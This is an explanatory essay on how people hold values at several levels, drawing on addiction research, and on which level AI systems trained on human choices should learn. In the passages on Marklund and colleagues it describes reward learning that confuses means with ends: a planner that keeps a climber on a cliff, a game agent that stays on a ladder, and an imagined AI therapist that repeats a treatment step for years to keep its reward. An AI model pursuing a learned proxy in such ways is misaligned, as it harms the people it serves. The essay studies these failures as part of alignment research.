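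| | Money | Other person's comfort | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucrative symbol | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.24 |
| Considerate symbol | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.24 |

If she has stored only the combined values, she will keep choosing the considerate symbol after hearing that the shocks have stopped. Storing money and comfort separately would let her ignore the comfort values and see that the lucrative symbol is now better.

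The participants behaved as if they had stored separate expectations about the money and the shocks. People who had been sparing the other person changed their choices at once when the shocks stopped, but not when the money stopped. Those who had been taking the money did the reverse. A model with separate expectations also fitted their choices better than one with a single combined value.

But people did not switch completely to the other symbol. They had learned less about whichever outcome mattered less to them, and they estimated its odds less accurately when asked. The bias also appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But the brain's response to unexpected pain in the other person's face did not depend on what a participant preferred, so those who kept taking the money apparently still registered the pain.

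So the conflict seems to last until the moment of choice, when people weigh the two outcomes. The weights are fairly general, since they also predicted how much a person in a separate task would give up to help someone. That consistency across situations is part of what defines an ultimate value. But a person can care steadily about others' pain without having any rule about it, and Fornari and colleagues did not test whether participants had such a rule.

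### When a drug inflates the lower levels

People addicted to a drug often say that taking it is a mistake, but take it anyway. In their case, a lower level seems to repeatedly override a higher one. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) offers a model of how this could happen.

The model is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, so its levels run from an overall plan down to single movements. Each level stores its own value for a course of action. The top level learns fastest because it treats the whole plan as one step, and each level below learns partly from the one above. At the end of a plan, in simplified notation, the prediction error at a given level is:

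δ = V(level above) − V(this level) + D

D is the direct effect of a drug on dopamine, and is 0 for food. With food, a level stops learning when its value matches the value above it, but with a drug an error remains at that point. Suppose both values are 10 and D is 4. The error is 10 − 10 + 4 = 4, so the lower value keeps rising until it reaches 14, where the error is 10 − 14 + 4 = 0. The next level down then learns from 14 and ends up at 18.

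In their simulation, the reward is worth 10 and a later punishment is worth −16. The table combines those figures with an invented D of 4 and four invented levels, on the assumption that the top level's estimate is accurate.

| Level | Food | Drug | Food, then punishment | Drug, then punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan | 10 | 10 | −6 | −6 |
| Second level | 10 | 14 | −6 | −2 |
| Third level | 10 | 18 | −6 | 2 |
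| Single movements | 10 | 22 | −6 | 6 |

With food, the punishment makes the value negative at every level. With the drug, the person's overall judgement is correctly negative, but the movements that lead to the drug still have a positive value. A punishment would have to be greater than 22 to make that value negative, although one of just over 10 is enough to make the overall judgement negative.

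The outcome then depends on which level is in control, which Keramati and Gutkin assume is the one most certain of its estimates. Early on that is the top level, because it learns fastest. After long practice the lower levels become more precise and take over. On this account, someone who has used a drug a few times is likely to stop when it starts to do harm, while someone who has used it for years may continue even though they call their drug use a mistake.

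Recordings from rats are consistent with this account. During three weeks of cocaine use, a cue for the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which the model treats as a higher level. Release in the dorsolateral striatum, which handles habits, appeared only after extensive training, and it disappeared when experimenters damaged the ventral striatum on the same side. The model reproduces this order, but Keramati and Gutkin designed it with these pathways in mind, and their published results come from simulating one animal. The recordings show where dopamine is released, but they do not show that values are higher at lower levels.

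The model also has trouble explaining gambling and the planning involved in drug use. Gamblers describe the same loss of control as drug users, yet no drug acts on their dopamine, so D should be 0 and all their levels should agree. Drug users also adapt when their routine is interrupted. A man whose dealer has moved away will often find another one, borrow money and invent an excuse for being late. If fixed routines drove his drug use, it should be easy to interrupt, and the planning he does belongs to the levels that are supposed to have lost control.

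Even where the model works, its top level is an estimate of what the drug will bring, all things considered, and not an ultimate value. A man who has vowed never to drink again has more than that estimate, and the model does not represent his vow. His failure should also last longer than Alexander's in the palace, because his inflated values remain after he leaves the bar.

### Wanting without liking

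Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction separates wanting a drug from liking it, and ties dopamine mainly to wanting. Berridge and others had found that rats with almost no dopamine still lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues, but will not go and get sugar themselves.

Keramati and Gutkin's equations contain something similar, because they count the pleasure of the drug separately from D. If tolerance reduces the pleasure from 10 to 2, the four values in the table become 2, 6, 10 and 14. The person now gets little enjoyment from the drug, but the value of the movements that lead to it is still higher than any value food can produce.

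The two theories differ about what happens when circumstances change. Inflated movement values have to build up through practice, so they should apply only to familiar routines. Wanting can arise at once, as it did in the salt-starved rats, and can drive a new plan as easily as an old one. Robinson and Berridge's account therefore fits the man looking for another dealer better, while inflated movement values better fit someone who lights a cigarette without noticing.

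Wanting and liking something are also both distinct from judging it to be good. One smoker enjoys every cigarette but thinks she should stop. When she smokes, a basic value overrides an ultimate one. Another smoker craves cigarettes just as much and also thinks he should stop, but he has not enjoyed one in years. No level of the hierarchy, as Rigoli describes it, controls his smoking, because the cigarette is not pleasant, predicts nothing pleasant, and breaks his rule.

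## Which level a machine should learn from human choices

A machine that watched the second smoker would see him buy a packet every morning and go out in the rain to smoke. If it inferred his values from these choices, it might start ordering cigarettes for him in bulk. Engineers already train AI systems on people's choices, using methods that rely on an often unstated assumption about which kind of value a choice reveals.

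### Three possible targets

One option is for the machine to work out a person's basic rewards, and Sarma and Hay's list of mammalian values might help it do so. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster, Butlin explains that this is attractive because people learn their other values from their innate rewards, so those rewards are the most fundamental and depend least on circumstances. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes instead wants engineers to study human social instincts as a model for an AI system's own reward function, because those instincts seem to prove that reward can produce a learner that isn't ruthless. Engineers would then copy the basic level rather than infer it from anyone's choices.

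Another option is to learn what people have come to want, as Sotala's definition of values suggests. Most researchers seem to take this option by default. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and only 9 per cent based them on principles.

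The remaining option is to learn the rules people endorse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that preferences adequately represent values and calls for systems that can reason about whether a person's preferences are justified. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, describes several designs that separate rules from goals. In one, an "ethical governor" checks an autonomous weapon's proposed targets against the laws of war and can veto them. In another, the machine learns two reward functions, one for its goal and one for ethical limits, and has to mediate between them.

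How a machine would treat the smoker depends on which level it learned. A machine that learned his basic rewards would find that he gets no pleasure from cigarettes, and might offer him something he does enjoy. If it learned his acquired wants, it would buy him more cigarettes, and if it learned his rules, it would help him stop.

### One choice, two explanations

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, a helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. The next table gives invented numbers for both cases.

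| Reason for her choice | Food | Enjoyment now | Expected effect on health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Vegetables | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Taste | Ice cream | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Health | Vegetables | −2 | +8 | 6 |
| Health | Ice cream | +7 | −5 | 2 |

Economists who estimate people's preferences face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives their standard formula, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(Q/σ). Q is the action's total value, including everything the person expects to follow, and σ measures how much other influences vary. If σ is 2, the woman chooses vegetables 88 per cent of the time in both cases. Someone who looks ahead therefore behaves exactly like someone who makes a one-off choice with Q as the immediate reward.

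### A climber stuck on a cliff

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when a machine mixes up the two columns. They write r for the person's real reward in each state, V for the value of the state if the person acts as well as possible from then on, and r̂ for the reward the machine has learned. The machine conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c (which must be positive) and k only stretch or shift the scale, which makes no difference to which behaviour is best. β is the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the learned reward is nine parts real reward and one part value.

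Their main example has three states, which we can picture as a climber's valley, cliff and summit. Her daily reward is 0 in the valley and −1 on the cliff, because climbing is cold and frightening. On the summit it is M, a large number, here 20. Each day in the valley she can try to reach the cliff, but because of the weather she succeeds with a probability of only ε, here 0.01. From the cliff she can go on to the summit the next day or stay where she is. From the summit she always returns to the valley.

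If she always tries for the summit, she waits 100 days on average, then spends a day on the cliff and a day on the summit. She earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 days, or 0.186 a day, which is the best she can do. The worst is −1 a day, from staying on the cliff. Yet being on the cliff has a high value because the summit is a day away. Relative to being in the valley, it is worth the 19 she is about to earn minus two days at her average of 0.186, which comes to 18.6. Being on the summit is worth 19.8 by the same measure.

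Suppose a machine plans her days to maximize the learned reward. In the table, the valley's learned reward is 0.

| Degree of conflation, β | Learned reward on the cliff | Learned reward per day if she keeps trying for the summit | Machine's plan | Her real reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | Summit | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | Summit | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | Stay on the cliff | −1 |
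| 1 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Stay on the cliff | −1 |

The plan changes when β passes about 6 per cent. The summit still has the highest learned reward, about 20 in every row, but she can collect it only once in 102 days, while she can collect the cliff's every day. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their general proof uses generous margins, so with M at 20 it covers only degrees above 67 per cent. They also derive the exact condition for this example, which gives the figure of 6 per cent.

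### How ordinary training makes the mistake

One common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The system then looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. *SP3O* (2026) reports that most such methods still assume people judge a clip only by the rewards within it.

Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people also care about where a clip ends. Suppose the climber compares a clip of herself going from the valley to the cliff with one of herself staying in the valley. Both start in the valley, so the valley's reward cancels out, and she prefers the first clip by 18.6, the difference in value between the two endings. The standard method leaves out anything after the clip, so it rates a day on the cliff as 18.6 more rewarding than a day in the valley, when it is 1 less rewarding.

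Their second theorem shows that the method learns V and treats it as r, as in the bottom row of the table, whenever each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and there is unlimited data. According to their third theorem, the climber then gets stuck on the cliff for almost any summit worth climbing to. When ε is 0.01, this happens for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more real reward, so the method learns a mixture of r and V, but the table shows that a mixture can be enough to leave the climber stuck.

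People seem to consider what will happen after a clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe two clips of a task in which every step has a reward of −1. Both clips last two steps and total −2, but the agent heads toward its goal in the first and away from it in the second. The clips are equally good if judged only by the rewards inside them, yet most people would prefer the first. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which preferences also depended on how capable people believed the agent to be. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people could bring their choices closer to what a method assumes, while rewording the question had less consistent effects.

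Something like what happened to the climber has already happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 study in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute is a step towards a cure, but once cured, the patient leaves and the therapist gets no more reward. A therapist that had learned to value the step might repeat it for years.

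### Where the result applies

The first and third theorems cover only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the person's real end is hard to return to and some valuable but unpleasant means is easy to repeat, but have not proved it. They also doubt that a real learned reward would be an exact mixture of r and V. Their calculations concern average reward over an unlimited future. If the climber had only a week left and was already on the cliff, continuing to the summit would earn nearly 20 at once under most of the learned rewards in the table, so a machine planning for that week would take her there.

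Many chatbots also avoid the simplest form of the problem. *Influencing Humans to Conform* points out that most language model training treats each reply as a single decision, so people have little to anticipate beyond it. But *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when people judge an unfinished piece of a model's reasoning, they do imagine how it will continue.

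Knox and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion by supposing that people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best available one. For the climber, every best step then scores 0, waiting in the valley without trying scores −0.19, and staying on the cliff scores −1.19. A machine that mistakenly treated these scores as rewards would still take her to the summit. The cliff causes trouble in the other analysis because that machine attaches its reward to being in a place, whatever the climber does next. However, Knox and colleagues' result holds fully only when the scores are exact. If learning errors make some loop of steps score slightly above 0, the machine may repeat it forever.

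### Learning goals and expectations separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that the machine should learn two functions from the same choices, one for the rewards in a clip and one for what the person expects after it ends. A chess player may nearly always prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. Their method can attribute that preference to the player's expectation of winning, so the machine doesn't learn to treat capturing queens as a goal in itself.

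The expectations do not have to be correct. In a simulation, two imaginary people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares. They made different choices because one of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. The method inferred the same goal from both sets of choices. However, it needed about 15,000 choices to estimate the rewards to within about a tenth of their range, which is a lot to ask of a person for such a small grid.

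The machine learns more from a comparison when both clips end in the same place, because the expectations cancel out and only the rewards inside the clips matter. For example, the climber could compare two trips that end on the summit, one with an extra day on the cliff and the other with an extra day in the valley. If she picks the day in the valley, the cliff is only a means of reaching the summit.

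The method assumes that a person has a fixed reward function and can tell from a clip whether their goals are being met. Marklund and Van Roy think it should be possible to relax the requirement that the reward depend on what the person can see. Relaxing it would matter for a goal such as being trusted, which no clip can show directly.

### When the means has become an end

All these results treat r as fixed, with the person's ends in it and their means in V. But people may come to want some of their means for their own sake, as Parkinson's rats seemed to when they kept working for a cue after its food had gone bad. Suppose that after some years the climber no longer minds the cold and has come to love climbing. If a day on the cliff now gives her a reward of more than about 0.2, staying there is the best life for her by her own reward function. The change in her reward function has then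 turned the machine's plan from the worst possible into the best possible.

Together, the theorems and the evidence on learned ends imply that it is not always a mistake for a machine to reward a means. Marklund and colleagues do not draw this inference, but they mention that evolution may have done something similar, since people want food and play for their own sake even though these are only indirectly related to passing on genes.

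The theorems still cover means that people have never come to enjoy, such as visits to the dentist, and anything they would drop as soon as it stopped working. They also cover means that have only partly become ends. If the climber likes the cliff a little, at 0.1 a day, the summit is still the better plan, but half a per cent of conflation is now enough to keep her on the cliff. This mistake is easier to make, but it is much less harmful because she gets 0.1 a day when she could have had 0.2. The theorems do not apply to someone like Mill's miser, for whom money has fully become an end, and they do not settle what a machine should do while a person's ends are still changing.

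The machine could look for such changes by asking the climber to choose between the two trips again. If she now picks the extra day on the cliff, climbing may have become an end for her. But she may also be choosing by an outdated estimate, which was the difficulty with the rats. And if the machine has been planning her days, it may have caused the change. A year of climbing could teach her to love it, and her choices would then seem to confirm what the machine had wrongly learned.

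Alignment research has paid limited attention to this possibility. Smart and colleagues judged that 53 per cent of the papers they reviewed treated values as static, but this is one of their less reliable figures because pairs of readers agreed on that question only about half the time.

### Inferring values from other values

People's choices reveal only a small part of what they care about, even to a machine that interprets every choice correctly. For example, hardly anyone has had to show by their behaviour that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a machine could infer this preference from values it already knows. A scorpion threatens a person's health, and nearly everyone values their health, so nearly everyone would object to the scorpion.

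In his main example, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. The value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Suppose that flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and that she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. The impact of the vaccine is (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.3) = 2. If the injection itself is worth −0.5, being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her. If she were already immune, being vaccinated would be worth −0.5, so she would not do it. When the machine sees her get the vaccine, it can reason backwards to infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then that she would probably like a colleague with a fever to stay at home.

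de Font-Reaulx thinks standard methods lose this information. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would tend to conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. That is the same confusion of reward with value that leaves the climber on her cliff. It also gives the machine no reason to expect Miriam to care about anything else to do with flu.

His approach depends on people's values fitting together rationally, and many of those values may not. Heylighen argues that different contexts bring out different values, which are often inconsistent. A means that has become an end would also mislead the machine. If it observed Mill's miser saving, it would infer that he wanted the things money buys, and might find him a bargain on a house he doesn't want.

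The approach works best for disasters that have never happened. A catastrophe would damage almost everything a person might care about, whether as a means or an end, so the machine doesn't need to get the structure of their values exactly right. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what the machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If a man smokes only because he thinks smoking is harmless, the machine could serve his current wish to smoke or the wish he would have if he knew smoking was harmful.

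### Reward as evidence

*Background* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the way people talk about their own values. Someone might say they expected to want something but were disappointed when they tried it. This sounds like correcting a belief, and Wentworth and Lorell take it literally. They propose that reward is evidence about what we value, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature, and that the brain weighs it much as it weighs other evidence.

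They give the example of eating escamoles, a Mexican dish. The first mouthful is delicious, so the eater concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone explains that they are ant larvae, and disgust lowers their value. Someone else says they are healthy, which raises their value again without any new reward, because the eater already values health. Finally, the eater reflects that people recoil from insects automatically, so the disgust is weak evidence about this food in particular.

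Bayes' rule shows how that last step works. Suppose the eater starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that escamoles are bad by the eater's own values, and that disgust has a probability of 0.8 if they are bad and 0.2 if they are not. Feeling disgust then raises the chance that they are bad to 80 per cent. But if almost anyone would feel disgust at eating insects, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.9, and the same feeling would raise the chance that escamoles are bad to only 51 per cent.

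This would help with the smoker. His craving is a strong signal, but nicotine would produce it whatever he valued, so a machine that reasoned this way would give it little weight. The comment *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* raises a similar case, of a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. Whether hurting people is one of his values depends on how much his refusal counts against his pleasure, and the proposal has no rule for deciding that.

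One reader raised a deeper objection, that learning about values implies there is a fact about what they are, and doubted that people's desires converge on fixed values. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell answer that a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of them would compactly describe the rewards the person gets. They accept that this might turn out to be false. A reader then asked whether the salt-starved rats, which hate salt one day and love it the next, changed their values or valued a balanced body all along. The reply was that the more compact description is the right one.

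By that standard, a means has become an end when a person's rewards are easier to describe with the new end than without it. This is a useful way to state the question, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a full record of anyone's rewards. Rewards also depend on upbringing. Another reader imagined a child who grows up among hard workers and comes to feel good about dutiful work, but who would have felt good about solving puzzles if raised by different parents. It isn't obvious whether this child has discovered the value of dutiful work or acquired it.

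### Would a rewarding life be a good life?

Butlin proposes that if a machine gave someone a life that scored highly on its target, that life should be good for them. He applies this test using a list of things philosophers have thought good in themselves, including pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement.

Basic rewards are a fairly good target for a machine to learn. A life rich in them would contain plenty of food and little pain or illness. It would also include real friends and family, if nothing else can supply as much social reward. Butlin thinks knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing. But psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play just for the sake of it, and some theorists explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a life high in reward would include some knowledge and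 skill.

He also gives reasons for doubt. An animal's brain produces its own reward signals, so someone could have a highly rewarding life, in the technical sense, by having an electrode stimulate their brain. If pleasure is the reward, life in Nozick's experience machine would also be highly rewarding. There may also be no single reward function to aim for, because people probably learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions. And if Juechems and Summerfield are right, reinforcement learning may be the wrong model of human choice altogether.

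Butlin's test becomes harder to apply when a person gets less reward by following their own rules. Rigoli's merchant still believes in free trade after it has ruined him. A machine that served his basic rewards would try to talk him out of that belief, while one that served his ultimate value would help him keep to it, even if he stayed poor. Butlin's list includes virtue, but it also includes pleasure and achievement and doesn't rank them.
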